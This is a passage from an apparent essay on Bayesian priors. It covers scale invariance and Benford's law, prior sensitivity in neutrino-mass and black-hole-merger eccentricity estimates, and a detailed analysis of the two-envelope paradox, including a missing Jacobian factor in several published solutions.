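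Scale invariance explains the form of Benford's law. The fractional part of log₁₀ x determines the first digit of x. For example, x starts with 1 when the fractional part is between 0 and 0.301. Changing units adds a constant to log₁₀ x, which moves the fractional parts around a circle of length one. If the frequencies of first digits are the same in every unit, the fractional parts must be uniform around the circle, and Benford's law follows. The uniform distribution is proper because the circle has a finite length, even though no proper distribution of x itself can be scale-invariant.

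But a table of data may not have this invariance. Most adults' heights start with 1 in metres and with 5 or 6 in feet. Even data with a wide range can lack it. If x is uniform between 0 and 1,000, all nine first digits are equally common. In a unit half as large, the same quantities run up to 2,000, and 56% of them start with 1. The law works well when the data are spread fairly smoothly on a logarithmic scale over several factors of ten, as the areas of countries are.

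Steady growth is one reason quantities spread out in this way. A bank balance that grows at a constant percentage takes as long to go from 1,000 to 2,000 as from 5,000 to 10,000, so it spends about 30% of its time starting with 1. The success of Benford's law shows that the 1/x prior resembles the actual distribution of many quantities. It is not evidence that the prior is the right way to express ignorance, because a statistician's ignorance of the areas of countries does not explain their first digits.

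### Weighing the neutrino

The choice of prior can also matter with a large data set if the data don't rule out a value of zero. Neutrinos are particles so light that nobody has yet measured their masses directly. Cosmologists estimate the total mass of the three types from its effect on how matter clusters. Experiments on how neutrinos change from one type to another show that this total is at least 0.06 electronvolts (eV).

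*Sound-Horizon-Agnostic Inference of the Hubble Constant and Neutrino Mass* (García Escudero, Mirpoorian and Pogosian, 2025) combines surveys of galaxies, supernovae and the cosmic microwave background to estimate this sum together with the Hubble constant, the present expansion rate of the universe. The two are positively correlated in these data, so the prior on one affects the estimate of the other.

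| Treatment of the mass sum | Estimated sum (eV) | Hubble constant (km/s per megaparsec) |
|---|---|---|
| fixed at the minimum | 0.06 | 70.0 ± 1.0 |
| 1/x prior from 0.001 to 3 eV | 0.205 | 71.5 (+1.4, −2.9) |
| uniform prior from 0 to 3 eV | 0.46 | 73.9 ± 2.2 |

Changing the prior more than halves the estimated mass and moves the estimate of the Hubble constant by 2.4, about one standard error. This shift is substantial because the main dispute in the field is between a value of 67.4 from the microwave background and one of 73.0 from a method based on pulsating stars. The estimate is near 73.0 under the uniform prior and between the two values under the 1/x prior.

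García Escudero and colleagues say that the uniform prior biases the result upwards. Real data can't establish this, because nobody knows the true values, but their simulations of future surveys support it. They generated data with a mass sum of 0.06 eV and a Hubble constant of 67.3. One combination of simulated surveys gave 67.4 with the mass sum fixed at its true value, but 69.6 with a uniform prior on it. Adding better galaxy surveys changed these results to 67.2 and 67.7, reducing the difference from 2.2 to 0.5.

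The 1/x prior in this comparison is not neutral either. Between 0.001 and 3 eV, it puts 51% of its weight below 0.06 eV, a range that experiments had already ruled out for the mass sum. Starting the prior at 0.06 eV would have used that knowledge and avoided an arbitrary lower cut-off.

### A circular orbit or a stretched one?

In January 2020, detectors recorded a neutron star merging with a black hole. A circular orbit has an eccentricity of zero, and more elongated orbits have larger values. If a pair formed from two stars born together, its orbit should be almost circular by the time detectors can observe it, so a clearly elongated orbit would suggest a different history, such as the influence of a third star.

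*Orbital eccentricity in a neutron star* (Morras, Pratten and Schmidt, 2025) reported an eccentricity of about 0.145, using a uniform prior from 0 to 0.4, and ruled out values below 0.028 with 99.5% confidence. *GW200105* (Jan, Tsao and colleagues, 2025) also used a uniform prior by default and found an eccentricity of about 0.12, with a 99% interval that excluded zero.

Morras and colleagues tried 1/x priors with lower cut-offs of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. All three results were consistent with zero eccentricity, but raising the cut-off moved the posterior towards larger values. They concluded that the 1/x prior was overriding the data, and warned that these calculations might not have fully converged. Their claim that such a prior has "negligible support" for eccentricities above about 0.1 is too strong, because a 1/x prior starting at 0.0001 gives those values 17% of its weight if its upper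 limit was also 0.4.

Two other priors, which fall off linearly and quadratically as eccentricity increases, provide better evidence, since both still gave about 0.14. But neither concentrates near zero as the 1/x prior does, so they don't test the case that matters most.

*A universal framework to identify eccentric binary mergers* (Clarke, Romero-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with three priors: uniform, 1/x from 0.0001 to 0.2, and a distribution from simulations of triple stars. It compared an eccentric orbit with a circular one whose plane wobbles, which can produce a similar signal. The data favoured the eccentric orbit by a factor of 11 under the uniform prior, but by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3 under the other two.

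This sensitivity arises because the detectors cannot measure very small eccentricities. Clarke and colleagues put the smallest measurable value at about 0.015, at the analyses' reference signal frequency. Below that, the likelihood is nearly flat, but a 1/x prior still gives equal weight to every factor of ten. With cut-offs of 0.0001 and 0.2, about 66% of its weight falls below 0.015, compared with only 14% if the lower cut-off is 0.01. The uniform prior from 0 to 0.2 puts 7.5% there, which is also a strong assumption if most such orbits are nearly circular.

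Clarke and colleagues replaced both priors with an average of three simulated populations, each representing a different way for such pairs to form. The data then favoured the eccentric orbit over the wobbling circular one by a factor of less than 2.5. This result depends on the simulations and on giving the three populations equal weight. But the populations can be checked against further detections, unlike the choice to start a 1/x prior at 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

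## The switching calculation and the missing factor of one half

If you find y dollars in your envelope, the expected value of z, the amount in the other one, depends on your prior for x, the smaller amount. If that prior is continuous, the calculation contains a factor of one half that several published versions leave out. The 1/x prior gives an expected value of 5y/4, but appears to give y when the factor is left out.

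### The expected amount for any prior

Let f be the density of x. You picked an envelope at random, so before you look, you are equally likely to hold the smaller or the larger check. The likelihood of each hypothesis is the density of the amount you find under that hypothesis.

If you hold the smaller check, y is x, and its density is f(y). If you hold the larger check, y is 2x, and its density is ½f(y/2), where the ½ is the Jacobian factor for doubling. The posterior probability that you hold the smaller check is therefore

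P(smaller given y) = f(y) / [f(y) + ½f(y/2)].

The other envelope holds 2y if yours is the smaller check and y/2 if yours is the larger. Weighting these two amounts by their probabilities gives

E(z given y) = y [2f(y) + ¼f(y/2)] / [f(y) + ½f(y/2)].

The ¼ is the Jacobian factor times the ½ in y/2. Vázquez derives an equivalent formula, and so does Tyler (2014) in *The Two-Envelope Problem*, a master's thesis on when a player should switch.

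Any constant in front of f cancels, so the formula also works for an improper prior. Under a uniform prior, f(y) and f(y/2) are equal, so you hold the smaller check with probability 2/3, and the expected value of z is 3y/2. Under the 1/x prior, f(y/2) is twice f(y), and the factor of ½ cancels the doubling. The odds are then even, and the expected value is 5y/4. If you find $100, you should expect $125 in the other envelope.

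Gill reaches the even odds more directly. The 1/x prior keeps its form when x is doubled, so x and 2x have the same density, and you can't learn which of them you hold from finding y. The converse nearly holds. *Why do we change whatever amount we found in the first envelope* (2014) points out that the odds can be even at every amount only if x is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, between 4 and 8, and so on. The 1/x prior meets this condition, unlike the uniform prior.

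Vázquez compares this with a computer game in which the amount you see is uninformative under any prior, like Ali's amount in the coin-toss game. You choose one of two hidden options, x or 2x. The computer then resets yours to $10 and the other to $20 if it was the larger or $5 if it was the smaller, so the other has an expected value of $12.50. In the ordinary envelope game, y is uninformative only under special priors such as 1/x, and then only away from the cut-offs.

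### Where the half comes from

The factor makes sense if you think of y as lying in a short interval, as Chalmers recommends in *The Two-Envelope Paradox*. Suppose you know only that your check is for between $100 and $101. If it is the smaller check, x lies between $100 and $101, a range one dollar wide. If it is the larger, x lies between $50 and $50.50, a range fifty cents wide.

A uniform prior gives the narrower range near $50 half the weight of the range near $100, so you are twice as likely to hold the smaller check. The 1/x prior is twice as dense near $50 as near $100, which offsets the difference in width and gives both ranges a weight of ln 1.01.

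The same thing happens with whole numbers, where no densities are needed. Suppose x is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to N, and your check is for y dollars, where y is at most N. If y is odd, you must hold the smaller check, because the larger one is always for an even amount. If y is even, x is equally likely to be y or y/2.

An even amount can arise in two ways and an odd amount in only one, so you find even amounts twice as often. You hold the smaller check every time you find an odd amount and half the time you find an even one, which is two times out of three overall, in agreement with the formula. The expected value of z is 2y for an odd amount and 5y/4 for an even one. Since even amounts are twice as frequent, the average multiple of y is 3/2.

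The naive 5/4 is correct for a player with this prior who sees an even number of dollars. A continuous amount is neither odd nor even, and a density in effect averages over the odd and even cases.

The whole-number version of the 1/x prior gives each number n a weight of 1/n. If you find an even amount y, then x = y/2 has twice the weight of x = y, so your chance of holding the smaller check is 1/3 and the expected value of z is exactly y. If you find an odd amount, z is 2y as before. An even amount is about three times as likely as the odd amount next to it, so the average of z/y is (3 × 1 + 1 × 2)/4, or 5/4, the same value that the density formula gives.

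We can also verify this from the random pick, which gives you the smaller check half the time. If x is uniform up to a limit L, your envelope holds more than L a quarter of the time, and then you certainly have the larger check. You must therefore have the smaller check in two thirds of the remaining cases, since 2/3 of 3/4 is 1/2. If the odds were even in those cases, you would have the smaller check only 3/8 of the time rather than half.

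### What the omission does

Leaving out the Jacobian factor gives the probability of holding the smaller check as f(y)/[f(y) + f(y/2)].

| Prior on x | P(smaller), factor omitted | Expected z, factor omitted | P(smaller), correct | Expected z, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | 1/2 | 5y/4 | 2/3 | 3y/2 |
| 1/x | 1/3 | y | 1/2 | 5y/4 |

For a power prior x^-s, f(y/2) is 2^s times f(y), and the Jacobian factor of one half reduces this ratio to 2^(s−1). Omitting the factor therefore gives the correct result for the next power, s + 1. The incorrect result for the uniform prior is thus the correct result for 1/x, and the even expectation that people have attributed to 1/x is correct for 1/x².

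Tyler writes the expected gain from switching under the prior x^-s as

y (2 − 2^(s−1)) / (2 + 2^s),

which is y/4 for s = 1 and zero for s = 2.

The mistake has probably been harder to notice because its result, 5/4, is familiar. The naive argument for switching also gives 5/4, and it is natural to suppose that someone who makes that argument has a uniform prior in mind. A formula without the Jacobian factor seems to confirm this by giving 5/4 for the uniform prior. Vázquez calls it "rather unfortunate" that this wrong result matches the right result for the Jeffreys prior.

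The factor also matters for ordinary, proper priors. Vázquez works through the exponential density λe^(−λx), for which the formula becomes

E(z given y) = (y/2) × (1 + 8e^(−λy/2)) / (1 + 2e^(−λy/2)).

The expected value of z is close to 3y/2 for small amounts and approaches y/2 for large ones. If the average of x is $100, you should switch if you find less than about $277 and keep your check if you find more. Without the Jacobian factor, the threshold would be about $139. If you find $200, the correct expected value of z is $227, but the formula without the factor gives $181, so using it would lead you to turn down a favourable exchange.

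Tyler treats the case where the prior describes the larger amount as a separate game, in which the host writes one check and then halves the amount for the other. If f is now the density of the larger amount, your y is the larger with weight f(y) and the smaller with weight 2f(2y), where the 2 is the Jacobian factor for halving. The uniform prior still gives 3/2 and the 1/x prior still gives 5/4, because a power prior keeps its shape when the quantity is halved or doubled. A player with either of these priors therefore needn't decide which amount it describes, though a player with an exponential prior must.

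### Why the half is easy to lose

The usual method of multiplying the prior by the likelihood seems to involve no Jacobian factor. The amount you found has a likelihood of 1/2 whether x is y or y/2, so the odds appear to be f(y) to f(y/2).

That recipe worked for a player who found $100 and had separate prior probabilities for x = 50 and x = 100. It fails here because it combines a density for x with masses for y. Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, explain that the rule for continuous quantities requires a joint density, which spreads probability over an area of possible pairs. The envelope game has no joint density for x and y because every possible pair lies on one of two lines, y = x and y = 2x. Using "smaller" and "larger" as the hypotheses avoids this problem because each gives y an ordinary density.

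A second explanation starts from the fact that finding exactly $100 has probability zero under a continuous prior. To condition on it, you have to take a limit of events with positive probability. Yan and colleagues warn that different choices of events can lead to different limits, a problem known as the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. They solve it by conditioning on the random variable you observe, which in simple cases means taking smaller and smaller intervals around its observed value.

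The formula without the Jacobian factor comes from using the wrong intervals. Suppose x may lie within a cent of $50 if you hold the larger check, and within a cent of $100 if you hold the smaller. The two ranges are equally wide, so the factor of one half disappears. But if x is within a cent of $50, the larger check is within two cents of $100. This would mean that you read your check less precisely when it is the larger one, even though you don't know which one you hold. Because you read y, the interval around y has to be the same in both cases.

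### The supposed "standard lore"

Vázquez cites three sources for the claim that the 1/x prior gives an even expectation: Chalmers's analysis, a 1992 article by the statisticians Ronald Christensen and Jessica Utts, and the physicist R. F. Streater's book *Lost Causes in and beyond Physics* (2007).

He is wrong about Chalmers, who includes the Jacobian factor in an unpublished 1994 analysis and corrects two other philosophers, Castell and Batens, for leaving it out. Chalmers then looks for a prior under which gains and losses are "truly equal" in probability for many amounts, such as 1/x between two cut-offs. Equal probabilities of 2y and y/2 give an expectation of 5y/4, the same result that Vázquez presented as a correction eighteen years later.

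The attribution to Christensen and Utts is more plausible. Neath and Farrar, in *Paradox Problems as a Tool for Understanding Statistical Reasoning*, present a Bayesian solution that they credit to the 1992 article. They give the probability of holding the smaller check as f(y)/[f(y) + f(y/2)] and state that the odds are even only if the smaller amount has an improper uniform distribution. If f is a density, both statements omit the Jacobian factor. With f(x) = 1/x, their formula gives an expected gain of zero from switching.

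In 1996, Christensen and Utts published a letter with Nelson Blachman correcting their article. The corrections probably included the missing factor of one half, since the formula credited to the article fails for continuous priors. If so, some authors missed the correction. Vázquez cites only the original article, as do Neath and Farrar, who wrote more than twenty years after the letter.

Their main point holds despite the mistake. They think the naive argument rests on confusing evidence with belief, since the amount you find supports both possibilities equally but that doesn't make them equally probable. This is right for an amount in whole dollars with separate prior probabilities. They also say that evidence and belief match when there is no prior information, which they identify with the uniform prior. But for a continuous amount, that prior gives odds of two to one.

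Vázquez attributes to Streater an expected value of 5y/4 under a uniform prior and an even expectation under 1/x. Leaving out the Jacobian factor gives both results, so a single mistake would account for them.

The omission goes back at least to 1989. For the coin-toss game, in which Baba receives double Ali's amount or half of it, Nalebuff gives the probability that Ali has the larger amount, when Baba finds y, as

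f(2y) / [f(y/2) + f(2y)],

where f is the prior for Ali's amount. He concludes that Baba can have even odds at every amount only if f is constant. If f is a density, two Jacobian factors are missing, a 2 for the halving and a ½ for the doubling. The correct odds are 4f(2y) to f(y/2), and they are even under the 1/x prior. Under a uniform prior, Baba should be 80% sure that Ali has more than he does.

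These mistakes affected more than the choice between uniform and 1/x. Castell and Batens believed they had proved that no proper distribution could make the naive reasoning work at every amount. Chalmers's counterexample is the density x^(−3/2) with a lower cut-off, which is proper and gives an expected value of at least about 1.12y at every possible amount. Omitting the Jacobian factor would make the expected value appear to be only 0.89y for most amounts.

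Nalebuff's column includes a similar argument by the economist F. Trenery Dolbear, who held that no proper density could make Baba want to trade whatever amount he found. Dolbear required f(2y) to be at least half of f(y/2), which no proper density can satisfy for every y. Including the Jacobian factors lowers the required fraction from a half to an eighth, and the proper density ½(1 + x)^(−3/2) meets this condition for every y.

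### When the formula without the half is right

If x is discrete, there is no Jacobian factor. For example, if the smaller amount x must be a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), the probability that a check for y is the smaller one is p(y)/[p(y) + p(y/2)], where p(x) is the probability that the smaller amount is x.

If the masses are instead proportional to 1/x and you find $8, then x = 8 has a weight of 1/8 and x = 4 has a weight of 1/4, so their probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. The expected value of z is ⅓ × 16 + ⅔ × 4, or $8, which equals the amount you found. The same holds for every larger power of two.

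These masses do not express ignorance of scale, so this result does not vindicate the disputed claim. Each power of two gets half the weight of the one before, so if the smallest possible value is 1, that value alone has a probability of 1/2. The 1/x prior gives every interval from x to 2x the same weight. Its counterpart on the powers of two therefore has equal masses, which make the odds even and the expected value 5y/4. Gill, too, treats equal masses on the powers of two as a discrete version of the scale-invariant prior.

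To turn a density into masses, you multiply it by the distance between neighbouring points. Neighbouring whole numbers are always one apart, so the density 1/x becomes the masses 1/n. The distance between neighbouring powers of two grows in proportion to x and cancels the 1/x, so the masses are equal.

| Possible values of x | Masses | Expected z |
|---|---|---|
| powers of two | proportional to 1/x | y |
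| powers of two | equal | 5y/4 |
| whole numbers | proportional to 1/x | y if y is even, 2y if odd; 5y/4 on average |

In their 2000 article on the paradox, the philosophers Clark and Shackel work with powers of two and say that, as far as they can see, continuous distributions raise no further significant issues. That is reasonable if the question is whether switching can seem favourable at every amount, because discrete and continuous distributions can both produce that result. But the prior that favours neither envelope differs between the two cases. It is proportional to 1/x for masses on the powers of two and to 1/x² for densities.

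Nalebuff also constructed an even expectation on the powers of two, but his numbers don't fit his description. He says the *smaller* amount is 2^n with a probability proportional to (√2)^-n, and calculates odds of two to one that Baba has the larger amount. Those odds require the probability to halve with each doubling of the amount. His probabilities fall only by a factor of √2, which would give an expected value of about 1.12y. His calculation does work for the coin-toss game if the probabilities describe Ali's amount. Ali then has either double or half of what Baba finds, and those two values differ by a factor of four, so their probabilities differ by a factor of two.

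### Errors in the corrected versions

Vázquez's results contain a slip. If x is uniform up to L and you find more than L, you must hold the larger check, so z is y/2. Vázquez prints y/4, although his general formula gives y/2. He also says that averaging his conditional expectations of z gives the same value as averaging y. If L is $100, the average of y is $75, but using y/4 when y is above L makes the average of z about $65.60, while using y/2 makes it $75.

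Gill takes x to be uniform between 1 and N and states that, for any amount between 2 and N/2, the probability of holding the smaller check is exactly 1/2. If the amount is continuous, the probability is 2/3 for any amount between 2 and N. He also says that the probability of finding an amount between 2 and N/2 approaches 1/4 as N grows, but it approaches 3/8. He is still right that the amount you find is informative about which check you hold, however large N is. The slip is surprising because later in the same paper Gill asks why so many well-known authors thought that x had to be uniform, when it is log x that must be.

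The limit of N/2 is a separate mistake, which Chalmers and Tyler also make. In both of their analyses, the prior describes the smaller amount, so the larger check can be for twice the maximum, and switching remains favourable up to the maximum itself. Chalmers says that if x is uniform up to 1,000, switching is always a bad idea above 500, and Tyler puts the limit at 1/2 when x is uniform up to 1. These lower limits would be right if the maximum applied to both checks.

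None of these errors affects the result for the 1/x prior. Vázquez tested that result by simulating a million games with x between $1 and $100. When the chosen envelope held an amount y from $2 to $100, the average amount in the other envelope followed the line 5y/4.

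## Why a gain at every amount is no reason to switch unopened

Under the 1/x prior, the expected value of z is 5/4 of y for every y, but this is not a reason to switch without opening your envelope. You can find the mistake in that inference by putting cut-offs on the prior and calculating what you would earn by always switching.

### Three ranges

Suppose x lies between L0 and L1 with a density proportional to 1/x. Your amount y then lies between L0 and 2L1. If y is below 2L0, you must hold the smaller check, because holding the larger one would put x below L0. The other envelope then holds 2y. If y is above L1, you must hold the larger check, and the other envelope holds y/2. If y is between 2L0 and L1, you are equally likely to hold either check, and the expected amount in the other envelope is 5y/4.

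Vázquez's simulated games, with cut-offs of $1 and $100, also followed this formula in the two outer ranges. At $100, the expected value of z drops from $125 to $50.

The average gain from always switching is the gain at each amount times the density of y, added up over all amounts. The density is c/y in the middle range and c/(2y) in the outer two, where c = 1/ln(L1/L0), or about 0.217 here. In the middle range the gain is y/4, so the product is c/4 at every amount. That range is 98 dollars long and contributes 98c/4, or $5.32.

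| Amount you find | Probability | Expected gain from switching | Contribution to the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 to $2 | 7.5% | y | +$0.11 |
| $2 to $100 | 85% | y/4 | +$5.32 |
| $100 to $200 | 7.5% | −y/2 | −$5.43 |
| all amounts | 100% | | $0 |

In more than nine games out of ten, you find an amount at which switching is favourable, yet always switching earns nothing on average. The losses above $100 come from the same pairs of checks as some of the gains below it. If the checks are for $80 and $160, switching is equally likely to gain or lose $80. The gain occurs when you find $80, which is in the middle range, and the loss when you find $160, which is in the top range.

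The average percentage gain from always switching is 25%, whatever the prior, because switching doubles your money half the time and halves it the other half. Ackermans accepts this calculation but rejects the rule that you should act on it. Each percentage is measured against the amount you already hold, which tends to be small when you gain and large when you lose.

Opening the envelope does help, because it lets you switch only when you find t dollars or less. If both checks are for less than t, you always switch, and if both are for more, you never do, so the rule earns nothing on average in either case. But if t falls between the two amounts, you exchange the smaller check and keep the larger. With the cut-offs above, a threshold between $2 and $100 earns about 5.4 cents per game for every dollar of t, up to $5.43 at $100. Higher thresholds earn less, and a $200 threshold earns nothing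 because you always switch.

You can therefore profit from even a rough idea of the scale. Vázquez gives the example of a television show that has never awarded more than $1,000. Gill describes a method for players who have no such idea, and it solves a puzzle Thomas Cover set in 1987. You pick the threshold at random from a distribution that gives some probability to every interval. The threshold then has some chance of falling between the two amounts, so you end up with the larger one more than half the time.

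### Moving the cut-offs apart

The top range becomes less probable as the cut-offs move apart, but the amounts in it grow.

| L1 (with L0 = $1) | Probability that y is above L1 | Share of the expected value of y | Contribution to the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 7.5% | 34% | −$5.43 |
| $1 million | 2.5% | 33% | −$18,100 |
| $1 trillion | 1.3% | 33% | −$9.0 billion |

The probability that the amount is in the top range falls to zero as L1 grows, but that range's share of the expected value stays at a third. For any finite L1, the expected loss from switching in the top range exactly cancels the expected gains below it. Setting L1 to infinity at the start removes the top range and leaves only the gains.

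The result 5y/4 for a particular amount y still holds in the limit, because moving the cut-offs further away doesn't change it once y lies well inside them. This isn't true of the average gain from always switching, which depends on amounts near the upper cut-off however far away that is.

The top range may be negligible in a single game, but its probability falls slowly as the cut-offs move apart. The upper cut-off would have to be about 10^150 times the lower one to reduce that probability to one in a thousand.

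### What your amount must reveal

Gill proves that under a proper prior, the amount y on your check can't be independent of whether you hold the smaller check. On average, y is greater when you hold the larger check than when you hold the smaller. Its distribution therefore differs between the two cases, so seeing at least some amounts must change the odds that you hold the smaller check.

This argument works only if the averages are finite. If they are infinite, Gill applies it to the arctangent of each amount instead. Because the arctangent increases with the amount but never exceeds a fixed limit, this keeps the two amounts in the same order and makes the averages finite. The proof doesn't use the factor of two, so it applies to any game with two unequal random amounts.

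Gill shows that the chance of holding the smaller check tends to fall as the amount rises. For any dividing line, that chance is at least 1/2 on average for amounts below the line, and at most 1/2 on average for amounts above it. The chance can still rise between two particular amounts. If x is a whole number of dollars, finding $99 proves that you hold the smaller check, while finding $98 does not.

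Under the 1/x prior over all positive amounts, x and 2x have the same distribution. No proper prior has this property, so Gill asks what happens when one comes close. He measures closeness by the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions. This difference is 15% for the 1/x prior restricted to amounts between $1 and $100, and 2.5% when the upper limit is raised to a trillion dollars. For a uniform prior, it stays at about 50% however high the upper limit is.

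Your amount becomes almost uninformative if and only if this gap approaches zero. Gill also proves that x then almost always lies far below its mean. Each doubling must have nearly the same probability as the next, so the probability spreads over more and more doublings, while the mean depends mainly on the highest few. If the upper cut-off on the 1/x prior is 10^100 times the lower one, x has a 96% chance of being less than a hundredth of its mean.

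### Proper priors that favour switching at every amount

No proper prior makes you equally likely to hold the smaller or the larger check at every amount, but switching can have a positive expected gain without even odds. If your check is worth y, switching gains y when yours is the smaller and loses y/2 when it is the larger, so you break even on average if the chance that yours is the smaller is 1/3. Some proper priors keep that chance above 1/3 at every amount.

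Norton (1998), in *When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us*, studies a family of them. One way to produce them is to start with $1 and toss a coin that lands tails with probability k, doubling the money after each tail and stopping at the first head. The result is x, and its probability of being 2^n is (1 − k)k^n. If you find an amount y above $1, then x is either y or y/2, with odds of k to 1. The expected gain from switching is

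y × (2k − 1) / (2(1 + k)),

which is positive for any k above 1/2. If you find $1, the other envelope must hold $2.

Broome's *The two-envelope paradox* (1995) had already shown that a player with a proper prior could face the paradox. Its example, which Clark and Shackel reproduce, has k = 2/3. If you find $16, the other envelope holds $8 with probability 3/5 or $32 with probability 2/5, an average of $17.60. The expected gain is 10% at every amount except $1, where it is 100%. As k approaches 1, the weights on the powers of two approach the equal weights of the discrete 1/x prior, and the 10% gain rises toward 25%.

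These priors have no upper cut-off, so there is no top range of amounts where switching loses on average. They also have infinite means. With k = 2/3, the mean of x is 1/3 + 4/9 + 16/27 + …, where each term is larger than the one before. Any prior that makes switching favourable at every amount must have an infinite mean. If the expected value of z given y exceeded y for every y, the overall average of z would exceed that of y, which is impossible for finite averages because y and z have the same distribution.

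Nalebuff extends this result to players who value an extra dollar less as they grow richer. Economists use a number called utility to measure how much an outcome is worth to someone. If two players would always want to trade, their expected utility must be infinite. Players whose utility has an upper limit therefore would not always want to trade.

### A sum that depends on its grouping

Norton looks for the expected gain from switching a sealed envelope under these priors. With k = 2/3, the checks are for $1 and $2 with probability 1/3. You therefore gain $1 with probability 1/6 and lose $1 with probability 1/6. The next pair, $2 and $4, adds a gain and a loss of $2, each with probability 1/9. Weighting every gain and loss by its probability gives the series

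1/6 − 1/6 + 2/9 − 2/9 + 8/27 − 8/27 + …

The terms keep growing, so the running total never settles. Grouping them in different ways makes the series appear to have different sums.

| Terms grouped by | Sum of each group | Apparent total |
|---|---|---|
| the pair of amounts | 0, 0, 0, … | zero |
| the amount in your envelope | 1/6, 1/18, 2/27, … | infinite gain |
| the amount in the other envelope | −1/6, −1/18, −2/27, … | infinite loss |

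Someone who decides to switch because it is favourable at every amount groups the terms of the expected-gain series by the amount in their own envelope, while the other player groups them by the amount in the other envelope. Norton concludes that the series has no sum, so the expected gain from switching a sealed envelope is undefined rather than zero.

Playing many games doesn't produce an answer either. Norton proves that for any sum, however large, the average gain per game is more likely than not to be further from zero than that sum after enough games. The average is as likely to be a loss as a gain, because a single enormous win or loss can outweigh all the other games together.

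You can still profit by switching only when you find an amount at or below some threshold. With k = 2/3, a threshold of $512 gains an average of about $2.22 per game, and the gain grows without limit as the threshold rises. But if you always switch, your winnings have exactly the same distribution as if you never switched. Norton points out that a player can profit only by breaking the symmetry of the game, for example by swapping at some amounts while the opponent agrees to every request.

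### Should expected values still guide the decision?

*The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox* (Chalmers, 2002) shows that the difficulty doesn't depend on one amount being twice the other. In its game, someone fills each envelope separately by tossing a coin until it lands heads, and puts in $2^n if the first heads comes on the nth toss. The expected amount in each envelope is infinite, so whatever finite amount you find in yours, you would prefer the other one. But this is no reason to switch before opening yours, since the envelopes are alike until you open one.

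Chalmers rejects the step from "better at each amount" to "better overall" when expected values are infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tacitly Infinite Decision Problems* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. Switching can be favourable at every amount only if the mean is infinite, and then both envelopes have the same infinite expected value, so neither is better.

Ackermans examines several principles that might still support switching. One is that your present valuation of an option should match the valuation you expect to have later. Another is that you should avoid an option if you are certain that you will later, and rationally, wish you had chosen the other. A third is that you should take an action if its expected gain is positive in each of a set of cases that covers all the possibilities. Ackermans keeps the standard definition of expected value and treats the envelope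 problem as a reason to doubt these principles.

This seems right for the first and third. The second has an exception for cases where you would regret either choice. A player who opens only the envelope she ends up with would regret either choice, because any amount she finds will make her want the other envelope. The principle supports switching only if she will see the contents of her first envelope whatever she decides.

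Gill thinks the problem is with expected values themselves. He argues that they matter because they approximate long-run averages. If the largest amounts are so rare that even a million games would hardly ever include one, a player's actual average will be far below the expected value. He therefore calls expected value "no guide to decision", both for priors with infinite means and for proper priors close to 1/x.

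This is a good warning about the mean of x. But when the prior has cut-offs, the expected gain from always switching is zero, which is correct. The mistake was leaving out the top range, not using expected values. Remote amounts also don't matter to a player who has found $100 and believes that the other envelope is equally likely to hold $50 or $200.

Clark and Shackel think that appealing to infinite means doesn't resolve the paradox. They construct a prior for which grouping the outcomes by the amount in your envelope gives a finite average gain from switching of 7/12 of a pound. Grouping them by the amount in the other envelope gives an average loss of 7/12, and grouping them by pairs gives zero. They argue that only grouping by pairs is correct, because it never counts a gain without the equally probable loss.

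They add a second game, in which someone first draws your amount and then flips a coin, with a bias that depends on that amount, to decide whether the other envelope gets double or half. They say you should always switch in this game and will gain 7/12 on average. But their rules give each assignment of amounts to the two envelopes exactly the same probability as in the ordinary game. No record of results could distinguish the two games, so it is hard to see how always switching could produce a gain in only one of them.

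Meacham and Weisberg (2003) object in *Clark and Shackel on the Two-Envelope Paradox* that these proposals go beyond standard decision theory, which doesn't rank switching against keeping when the expected gain is undefined. Clark and Shackel reply in *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure* that a calculation must reflect both the evidence and how the amounts came about. They also maintain that looking inside your envelope should make no difference unless you find the smallest possible amount.

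Meacham and Weisberg are right to reject the advice that a player who finds $16 should ignore the amount. Under Broome's prior, she gains $1.60 on average by switching. She would lose that gain by following the advice, even though always switching offers no advantage.

### When a coin decides the other amount

In Nalebuff's coin-toss game, a fair coin decides whether Baba gets double or half of Ali's amount, so Baba's expected amount is 5/4 of Ali's, whatever amount she finds. Even if she finds the largest amount she could have, Baba is still equally likely to have double or half of it. There is therefore no range of amounts where she expects to lose by switching, and so nothing to cancel her expected gains.

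If Ali's amount follows the 1/x prior between $1 and $100, it averages $21.50, and Baba's averages $26.87. Ali therefore gains an average of $5.37 per game by always switching, whether or not she opens her envelope.

Baba's position is much less favourable, although it looks similar to him at most amounts.

| Amount Baba finds | Probability | Expected amount in Ali's envelope | Contribution to his average gain from switching |
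|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 to $2 | 15% | double his | +$0.16 |
| $2 to $50 | 70% | 5/4 of his | +$2.61 |
| $50 to $200 | 15% | half of his | −$8.14 |

In most games Baba can calculate correctly that switching would gain him 25% on average. But if he always switches, he loses the $5.37 per game that Ali gains.

Ali can count on this profit only if Baba has to trade. Nalebuff prints a graduate student's argument that two players who both understand the game and know the upper limit on Ali's amount would never agree to a trade. Suppose the limit is $100. If Baba finds more than $50, he knows that Ali has half as much, so he refuses. If Ali finds more than $25, she knows that Baba will refuse if he has double her amount and accept only if he has half, so she refuses too. Baba then has the same reason to refuse above $12.50, and so on down to the smallest amounts.

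Vázquez's computer game, which always resets your option to $10, is asymmetric in the same way, and always switching gains an average of $2.50 per game. Vázquez suspects that people fall for the paradox because they replace the ordinary game with this one without noticing. They imagine finding $10, treat that figure as fixed, and picture someone doubling or halving it to fill the other envelope.

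## Which priors give even or unbiased expectations

Switching envelopes breaks even on average when your chance of holding the smaller check is 1/3. Away from the cut-offs, the 1/x prior makes that chance 1/2, which is too high to break even. A prior that falls more steeply than 1/x makes it more likely that yours is the larger check.

### The power priors

Under the power prior x^-s, your chance of holding the smaller check is 1/(1 + 2^(s−1)), and the switching formula becomes

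E(z given y)/y = (2 + 2^(s−2)) / (1 + 2^(s−1)).

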